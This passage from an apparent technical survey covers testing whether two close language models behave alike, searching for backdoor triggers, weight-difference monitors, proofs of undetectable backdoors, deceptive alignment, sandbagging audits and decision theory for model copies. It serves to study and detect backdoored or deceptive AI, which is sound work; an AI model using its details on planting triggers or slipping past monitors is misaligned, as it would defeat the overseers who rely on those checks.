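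Self-disagreement matters even when a model always takes its most likely token, because of rounding in the arithmetic. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions, where it scored 42.43%, and then compared other runs with that one:

| Second run | Answers that changed between right and wrong | Accuracy |
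|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same setup | 1.31% | 42.45% |
| Same weights, different software or hardware | 2.40–2.76% | 42.45–42.58% |
| 8-bit weights | 4.45% | 42.32% |
| FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format | 8.71% | 42.48% |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | 40.70% |

A tester who saw 2.5% of answers change couldn't conclude that the weights differed. With the FP8 copy, 8.71% of answers changed, which is well above what reruns and hardware changes produce, so that copy behaves differently, although it is no less accurate.

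The number of repeats also matters, because scores vary between runs. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in pictures, ran every model three times under each condition before comparing them. The scores had a standard deviation σ of 0.70 percentage points between runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so a gap must exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 1.9 points, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Without repeats, even the direction of an effect can be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an effect that changed from +23.3 to −9.3 points when the same experiment was run again.

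Two versions of a model sometimes differ no more than repeated runs of the same version do. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), two runs of the same Claude or Gemini model gave scores 0.27 to 0.39 points apart on average, while most pairs of different models were 0.67 to 0.88 apart. Two settings of Claude Opus were 0.38 apart. This is consistent with the two settings judging alike, but noise could hide a small difference.

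### Scoring the same text or letting each model write

For language models, the tester also has to choose which text the models read. In a same-text comparison, the base model writes an answer, and the copy predicts each token of that answer from the tokens before it. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) defines measures for the share of positions where the copy's top choice differs from the base model's token and the number of tokens before the first difference.

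This method can also detect changes too small to alter any output. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its fine-tuned copy over ordinary web text and listed the tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most at each position. The tokens that appeared in the most lists often revealed the training topic. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may raise the logit for "cake" in unrelated text without ever outputting the word. In models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to more than a third but fewer than half of the biases.

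A same-text comparison doesn't show what the copy would write after a flip, because the tester makes it continue from the base model's text at every token. Averaging over tokens also hides where the flips happen, since every flip counts the same. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that rounded models diverged most from their originals at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning, and least at mathematical symbols and formatting.

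Comparing free-form answers shows what users would receive. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, point out that two models can begin an answer with the same token and then justify or qualify it differently. They show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models' answers differ. Another language model then uses the description to judge which of the two models wrote each new answer. The researchers keep a description only if these judgments are more accurate than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tried. When they instructed one of two copies of a model to adopt a hidden persona, the method identified each of the 36 personas in every run.

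When two models write freely, it is hard to tell what caused their outputs to differ, because choosing differently at a single near-tie between tokens can change all the text that follows. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) therefore records where two outputs first diverge. Scoring both models on the same text is better for counting changed decisions, while letting them write freely is better for finding out whether those changes matter.

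### What a clean result proves

Suppose the models disagree on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent tests all show agreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so

upper limit ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues) recommends to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 10,000 tests without a disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be 0.03%. At that rate, the copy would make 3,000 different decisions over ten million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that models often receive orders of magnitude more requests in use than in testing, so testing can miss failures that occur later,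 even if the test prompts resemble real requests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a test would find nothing at various rates of harmful output. The same figures apply to disagreements:

| True rate | 520 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
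| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Triggers can be far rarer than this. If a trigger occurs in one of every billion prompts, the chance that a million random tests include it is about 0.1%, or 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Reaching a 95% chance would take about three billion tests.

The rule of three applies only when the count is zero, and two models will rarely show zero disagreements if each one's answers to the same prompt vary between runs. The tester can instead count a specific behaviour that neither model should ever show, such as running a harmful command.

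The tests must also be independent. Many test sets contain families of similar prompts, and a model that passes one prompt in a family will probably pass the others. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the family size and r is the correlation within families. For families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts count as about 2,900 independent ones and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

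Most importantly, the limit applies only to the distribution of inputs the tester sampled from. If the test prompts are all in English, the models could agree on any number of them and still disagree often in French.

### Searching for a trigger

A targeted search looks for inputs likely to reveal a difference, rather than sampling at random. Its value depends on how well it separates models that have a hidden behaviour from models that don't. Suppose a search finds the behaviour in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model has the behaviour are multiplied by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth. By Kaur's calculation, random testing would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000. If the search's false-alarm rate were 85% instead, finding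 nothing would reduce the odds by only a third.

The 90% figure has to come from testing the search on models known to contain such a behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 models for this purpose from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging one famous person. The triggers included a single token ("pls"), a longer phrase, a group of related names and a style of slang.

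The tester in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger, the training data or whether the model has a backdoor. The tester also has no clean model to compare it with.

The simplest method worked best. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some failures are unsurprising because the backdoor itself hardly worked. In the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, even the strongest negative-tone backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time.

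These results overstate what a tester could achieve, because the list already contained the trigger and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. A tester could try every token on its own, but not every three-token phrase, since 24,000 tokens can form about 14 trillion of them. Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger don't need a list of candidates, but they never recovered the real trigger. Instead they found general jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

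Jailbreaks also caused false alarms in the ranking. In one 4-billion-parameter model trained to label prompts, 97% of the random tokens made it call harmful prompts safe, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. In another backdoored copy of the same base model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of the jailbreaks by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the input and the weights behind the safe behaviour. Someone comparing a copy with its base model can use a simpler check, because a string that works equally well on both is probably not a planted trigger.

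Triggers based on meaning were easier to find, because a tester would only have to try a related name. After training on names for Joe Biden, an 8-billion-parameter model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

Skilled people struggle with such searches too. Kocher and colleagues describe a competition in which teams looked for 52 hidden biases, and some failed after tens of hours of work. In another, auditors had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one correctly.

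### Misleading results

Two models can have nearly equal accuracy and still answer many questions differently. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and compression changes 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones, close to what Dutta and colleagues measured for a 4-bit Llama 2 70B. The compressed model loses 30 right answers. It also changes 52 wrong ones, and if 40% of those become right, it gains about 21. Accuracy falls by less than one point even though 82 answers changed, so a comparison that gives only the two totals can be misleading. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) could preserve benchmark accuracy with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, but needed 5 to 6 bits to keep the average total variation within 0.01.

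The remedy is to compare the models question by question. If the copy is as accurate as the original, a flip is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The chance that 65 or more of 100 flips go from right to wrong is then only about 0.2%. This is McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues used to detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 percentage points.

A second mistake is to test on prompts unlike those the models receive in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries represent ordinary use, so the test sets may still be close to what attackers write. Possible signs of this mistake are that the test prompts share a few templates, or that the two models disagree more on a sample of real requests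 than on the test prompts.

Averages can also hide a group of inputs on which the models differ. In Kübler and colleagues' experiment, the 8-bit copy lost so little accuracy overall that chance alone would produce a loss at least that large 21% of the time. For the benchmark with the clearest loss, that figure was 1.4%, even after adjusting for having picked the worst of six. Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models stayed within about 2.5% of clean ones on average, but differed by up to 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

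Reporting each group separately exposes such differences and shows how little testing some groups received. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, in drug trials, the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of 10,000 clean tests were in French, the limit for French is 3%, a hundred times the overall limit.

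## Looking for hidden behaviour in the weight difference

The size of the weight difference between two models is a poor predictor of how their behaviour differs, but its structure can show which inputs the change affects, even if nobody has tested them. A tester who has both models' weights therefore doesn't have to guess which input contains a trigger.

### Equal sizes, different structures

Fine-tuning changes a layer's output by ΔW a, where ΔW is the weight difference and a is the layer's input activations. The size of this change depends on how well a matches the patterns that ΔW responds to.

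Suppose two weight differences are nine-by-nine matrices, each with a Euclidean length of 3. The concentrated one multiplies the part of the activations along a single direction by 3 and the rest by 0. The even one multiplies activations by 1 in all nine directions. For activations of length 1, the even difference always changes the output by 1. The concentrated difference changes it by 3 if the activations point along its one direction and by 0 if they are perpendicular to it, so a tester who knows that direction knows which inputs to check.

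The singular value decomposition splits the weight difference ΔW into pairs of input and output directions of varying strength. TinyLoRA applies the same decomposition to a weight matrix.

### Monitoring the main directions of change

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the strongest pairs to monitor a fine-tuned language model while it runs. They decompose the weight differences of two matrices in each layer and keep the 20 strongest output patterns from each matrix, or 1,280 patterns for a 32-layer model. They then measure the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each pattern, and record the lowest and highest values seen so far.

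The monitor flags an input if any token's value falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it. Suppose ordinary conversations have produced values between −0.08 and 0.11 for one pattern. If a prompt reaches 0.35, the monitor flags it and raises the upper limit to 0.35. A later prompt that reaches 0.34 passes, so the monitor may catch a trigger only the first time someone uses it.

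False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more ordinary inputs. If n inputs come from the same source, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low for a given pattern is at most 2/n, so the chance of a false alarm across t patterns is at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 patterns and a million inputs, this limit is about 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They also tested models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a topic, where the monitor had to flag questions about that topic:

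| Model | Prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four types of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, several triggers at once | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained, three types of trigger | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
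| Unlearned Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and computer security | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

On the five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, a competing method that uses only the model's outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% on each model.

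Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 27% result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the ordinary conversations. Those words had probably widened the normal range before the test began. The monitor did much better with rarer trigger words.

The patterns also seem to affect behaviour. By adjusting activations along them, Zhong and Raghunathan restored 77% of one unlearned model's original performance on a biology test and 39% on a computer security test.

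The same patterns can help a tester who doesn't know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, collected those with the most extreme values for each pattern, and had a language model summarise them. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen 2.5's patterns, two of Llama 3.1's and one of OLMo's. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The pattern counts correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but they didn't predict the order of the other two.

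This kind of audit finds a behaviour only if some conversation in the collection brings it out. Like random testing, it misses a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

### Naming a trigger without running the model

Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights alone, without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to "ledger", the weight difference in the early layers that process this token should act on it unusually strongly.

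The test models learned to answer questions about capital cities, with the trigger phrase in 12.5% of the training examples. Other examples contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers, so that the method couldn't succeed just by finding a phrase that appeared often. Khilar also kept the table of initial token values fixed during fine-tuning, because earlier methods had found triggers by looking for changes there.

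A token's activations change as they pass through the network, so the method first runs the trusted base model to measure x(k), the typical input that token k produces at each layer. It then calculates a score for each token at each place it examines in the early layers:

σ(k) = the average length of ΔW x(k) over the matrices that read the token there.

Here ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tuned copy of the same base.

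The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same directions whatever the training data. When Khilar ranked all the tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of +0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with the scores the same token gets when only clean fine-tunes are compared with one another:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

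where μ(k) is the average of those clean scores and s(k) is their standard deviation.

Suppose the token "the" has a score of 10, and its clean scores average 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is 0.4. If "ledger" has a score of 3, and its clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 10. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above "the", even though its raw score is lower.

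The method keeps each token's highest standardised score across the places examined, discards punctuation and short fragments, and selects the top remaining token. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it selected "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the scoring formula before creating the triggers for the main test. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The 14 models were trained separately but used only six different triggers. In another comparison on three triggers, the standardised scores found all three and the raw scores found none.

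The standardised scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flagged a model if its highest score exceeded the highest score from a separate set of clean models. This caught every backdoor, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The overall size of the weight differences had caused these false alarms. Rescaling every difference to a typical size removed both, and the test still caught every backdoor. With only six clean models, though, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 39%.

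Khilar's method needs only a few clean fine-tunes, which can come from an unrelated task. Other detectors that use only weights need a large collection of models already labelled clean or poisoned. One that Khilar cites used 400 clean and 100 poisoned LoRA updates for each base model, and it classifies an update as clean or poisoned rather than returning a token.

It isn't known whether the method works on large models. The main tests all used one task and one planted behaviour, in models with at most 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose accuracy fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An adversary who knows how Khilar's method works can defeat it.

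### The trace is not the mechanism

Finding a trigger's trace in certain weights doesn't mean that those weights produce the behaviour. Khilar tested this by resetting every weight the method covered to its value in the base model. The model still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 97% of triggered prompts.

Resetting whole layers showed that the backdoor was spread over roughly the first eight layers, with so much duplication that no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for it. To remove the behaviour, Khilar had to reset the first 7 layers in one model, the first 9 in another and the first 15 in a third. The trace can also outlast the backdoor, as the method still ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor no longer worked.

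The named token is therefore best treated as a lead, which a tester can check by putting it into prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. Knowing the token can also help block the backdoor. For six triggers, deleting the named token from every prompt reduced trigger success from 100% to an average of 5%, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. In another set of models, an extra round of fine-tuning on clean data left trigger success at 99%.

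### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

For some networks, detecting a backdoor is provably infeasible, so a better method can't always find one. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish testers with query access, who can submit inputs and see the outputs, from testers with full access, who can also read the weights.

The proof for query access uses digital signatures. A secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. In a loan application, the signature could be in the last digits of the requested amount. Without the secret key, finding an input that triggers this change would require forging a signature.

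This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Even a tester with full access to the network can't find a triggering input, but they might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. The adversary replaces these weights with others that look random but contain a pattern. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie newer forms of encryption. For ReLU networks, it would require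 solving sparse PCA, which means finding a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which a cloud of random points is slightly stretched.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept because developers normally go on to train the random weights. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the proofs to deeper networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They construct backdoors that are hidden even from a tester with full access to the network and unlimited computing power. The total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored networks is small, so no test can reliably tell them apart. The first layer must again be random and untrained, with far fewer outputs than inputs. The later layers can be trained, as long as they don't stretch or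 shrink differences between inputs too much.

The backdoor in this construction also differs from a trigger for a chosen action, because it lets its owner change any input greatly while keeping the output almost the same. This could help disguise a harmful file as a harmless one. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the earlier lattice-based backdoor: someone without the secret can fool that network even more effectively than the backdoor's owner can.

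*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a backdoor in a pre-trained image classifier can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the model. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard, and the clean model it uses for comparison is a copy of the pre-trained classifier with added noise.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

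Even if nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean function with yes-or-no answers.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a share ε of all inputs.
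4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it might make the two cases look exactly alike, and the defender could then only guess.

The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's answers to random inputs. If triggers are rare, these inputs probably won't include one, so the new function won't learn the backdoor. The defender then compares the two functions' answers on a suspicious input, repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the results.

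The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer, but large enough to learn from. The size needed for learning depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the permitted functions can produce every possible combination of answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. A sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer, and a learner with unlimited computing power can use it to predict new answers with an average error of at most 0.5%. If the backdoor changed one answer in 1,000, the same 20% limit would allow only 200 examples, which is too few to learn from.

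Christiano and colleagues prove that no strategy can do better by more than a constant factor. The defender's best chance of winning approaches 100% only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to defend against in this game, although they are harder to find by random testing. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for a large language model the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

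The strategy may also take too long to run. An efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the permitted functions from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

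A defender can sometimes do better by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. A backdoor that changes very few answers must be at a leaf that very few inputs reach, and such a leaf usually lies many tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of uniformly random inputs can reach a leaf 20 or more tests deep, since each such leaf receives at most one input in 2²⁰. The defender can therefore flag every input that reaches a leaf that deep, which takes no more time than running the tree once.

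Neural networks have no equally simple warning sign, and an attacker can rearrange a computation to remove such a sign. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor that only one input triggers. Every step in the formula still receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looked only for rarely used steps would miss the backdoor.

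Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of being in training. They note that their game is an imperfect model of this. The deceptive behaviour would come from training and its trigger wouldn't be random, so learning a new function could reproduce the same problem. But the defender might have the training data and a record of the training process, which the game doesn't provide.

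### Do the proofs apply to fine-tuned models?

The undetectable backdoors described above require an adversary who controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. An adversary who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less control, because training determines how the network represents the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors from poisoned data would probably be detectable.

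Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with enough labelled examples can learn the trigger rule of a backdoor installed through poisoned training data. The proof assumes that the model gets information about the rule only from labels that mark each training input as triggered or not. If training on those labels installs a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. It follows that poisoned data can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

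Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a different secret number, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the accuracy on new lists was:

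| | Backdoored model | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rule | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard rule | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the backdoored models still classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. The defender also matched the attacker closely on three published types of backdoor, based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice.

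The theorem is of limited use to a tester because it assumes that the tester already has representative examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide them. Another experiment used an existing search method to find the examples. This worked well for triggers made of one or two strings but needed more examples for triggers of three to eight. For triggers of ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also covers only learning the trigger rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a tester can tell whether a model has a backdoor.

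Researchers therefore disagree about how far the impossibility proofs apply in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted source must accept the risk of a backdoor. Kaneko argues that when a backdoor comes from poisoned data, the only obstacle is obtaining examples of the trigger. Khilar accepts the impossibility proofs for adversaries who construct the weights and sees the 14 successes as an example of Kaneko's claim. But Khilar's method used no triggered examples, so its success doesn't follow from Kaneko's theorem and may not extend to larger models or other backdoors.

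A developer who fine-tuned a model on outside data can reasonably hope that a backdoor would leave a readable trace in the weight difference. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't verify how its weights were produced, so finding no such trace is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor.

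## Whether two close models count as one decision-maker

Two close models that pass every test and inspection may still disagree on some inputs. Whether they count as one decision-maker matters most when a model has to choose an action whose result depends on what its copy does. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and scores as follows:

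| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both players score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players are copies that always choose alike, the only possible scores are 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting.

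### Three ways to reason about a copy

In causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter. The copy decides separately, so the player can't affect the probability p that it cooperates. Cooperating scores 3p on average and defecting scores 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is always higher, so defecting is the better choice under this theory, even against an exact copy.

Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence of what the copy will do. If the player cooperates, the copy almost certainly does too, so the expected score is about 3 for cooperating and about 1 for defecting. The theory therefore recommends cooperating.

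Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, but for a different reason. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that both players compute. The player chooses the output that would have the best results, given that the copy's choice would change with it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes this as intervening on the algorithm rather than on the action.

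If V is the player's score and a is the option under consideration, the three theories choose the a that maximises these averages:

- Causal: E(V | do(action = a))
- Evidential: E(V | action = a)
- Functional: E(V | do(output of the decision function = a))

Here "do" means setting something to a value and updating only what depends on it. The copy's choice depends on the output of the function it shares with the player, not on the player's action.

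Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, even if its design is different. But if both happen to be pink, painting one green won't change the other. The copies are therefore linked because they compute the same function, not because their hardware is similar. By the same reasoning, similar weights don't link them either, since reordering a network's hidden units can change its weights a lot without changing the function it computes.

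Evidential and functional decision theory disagree when a correlation comes from something other than a shared decision computation. Suppose a lesion makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, in its standard form, advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Functional decision theory permits it because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision.

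### Objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that defecting is rational even against a twin. He accepts that twins who cooperate do better, but thinks some situations reward irrational choices. His example is someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under functional decision theory, the person should refuse, because a blackmailer who can reliably predict people's responses seldom blackmails those who would refuse. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

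A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that people who would refuse blackmail still do better on average, since they rarely face it. Schwarz agrees that this is often true of selfish people, but he would compare how people do once they face the same choice. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

Schwarz also gives a stranger example, in which a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and his father probably faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have them. The commenter replied that the case is impossible if every generation is certain to reason alike, because nobody in the family would ever have had a reason to start having children. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's reasoning was probably the same,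 not certainly, and that he could see no sense in which people who follow the theory do better in this case.

Schwarz also suggests getting copies to cooperate by making them care about each other. If each player values the other's score as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6, mutual defection 2, and any mixed outcome 5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, even under causal decision theory and with players that aren't alike.

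A more technical objection is that the theory requires impossible suppositions. If a function's output is "defect", supposing that it is "cooperate" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the player can't use the supposition to work out what would happen. Kocurek replies in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most people don't know which function they compute, and can consider the possibility that it is a different one. The problem remains for an agent that is certain of its own function, such as an AI system that can read its source code. Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, thinks the problem can be solved even then, but considers the best solution an open question.

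The objection that matters most for neural networks is MacAskill's argument, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), that no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and shows none wherever ours has one. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative".

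One answer is to count two processes as the same if a simple translation turns one into the other. Two copies of a language model barely need a translation, because they read and write the same tokens. But MacAskill makes a related objection that a tiny physical change could suddenly reverse the theory's recommendation, and this applies directly to fine-tuning. Each training step changes the function slightly, and the theory doesn't specify how much change it takes before the model no longer counts as a copy.

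### When a copy computes the same function

An exact copy of a model makes the same choice as the original if both get the same input and random draws and do the same arithmetic. If any of these differ, their choices may differ too. For example, a prompt that calls one model "player 1" and the other "player 2" gives them different inputs.

A fine-tuned copy may agree with its base model on almost everything and still play this game differently. Training on insecure code changed some models' answers to unrelated questions, so training unrelated to games could change how a copy plays one. The sentence that tells a model it is facing a copy could even trigger a backdoor.

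Agreement on a single input isn't enough to link two choices. Suppose a model considers the game carefully and cooperates against a program that always cooperates. Their choices match, but the program would cooperate even if the model defected, so the model could defect and score 5 instead of 3.

A better test of whether two close models count as one decision-maker is to compare their choices across a range of relevant inputs, such as many versions of the dilemma with different wording and payoffs. If the models cooperate in the same versions and defect in the same others, their choices probably come from much the same computation. Requiring agreement on every input would be too strict, because a copy that translates one word differently would count as a separate decision-maker, even though the difference has nothing to do with the game.

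Such a test gives a degree of agreement, which functional decision theory can't yet use. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an imperfect model of an agent is still linked to the agent's choice, but more weakly. They describe finding such links from observation as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Soares and Levinstein also acknowledge that there is no full theory of similarity between functions. So there is no agreed way to treat a base model and a copy that computes nearly the same function.

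### How much agreement cooperation requires

Evidential decision theory can handle partial agreement because it needs only probabilities. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The average scores are

cooperate: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

defect: 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, which simplifies to q > 5/7, or about 71%. With q = 0.8, cooperating scores 2.4 and defecting 1.8. With q = 0.6, cooperating scores 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

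q has to be estimated from the two models' choices in this game. Suppose a copy agrees with its base model on 9,990 of 10,000 prompts, and the ten exceptions are the only prisoner's dilemmas in the set. A base model that used the average agreement of 99.9% as q would cooperate, for an expected score of about 3. It would actually score 0, because the true q is zero and the copy would defect. Weight distance is an even worse substitute for q, since it doesn't predict which decisions will change.

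Even the rate of agreement in this game can be misleading if one choice is much more common. Suppose two models each have an independent 95% chance of defecting. They agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, well above 5/7. But when one cooperates, the other still has only a 5% chance of cooperating, so cooperating scores 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 on average, and defecting scores 0.95 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.2.

A tester should therefore measure agreement separately for each choice. If q_C is the probability that the other player cooperates when the model does, and q_D is the probability that it defects when the model does, cooperating is better when

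3q_C + 4q_D > 5.

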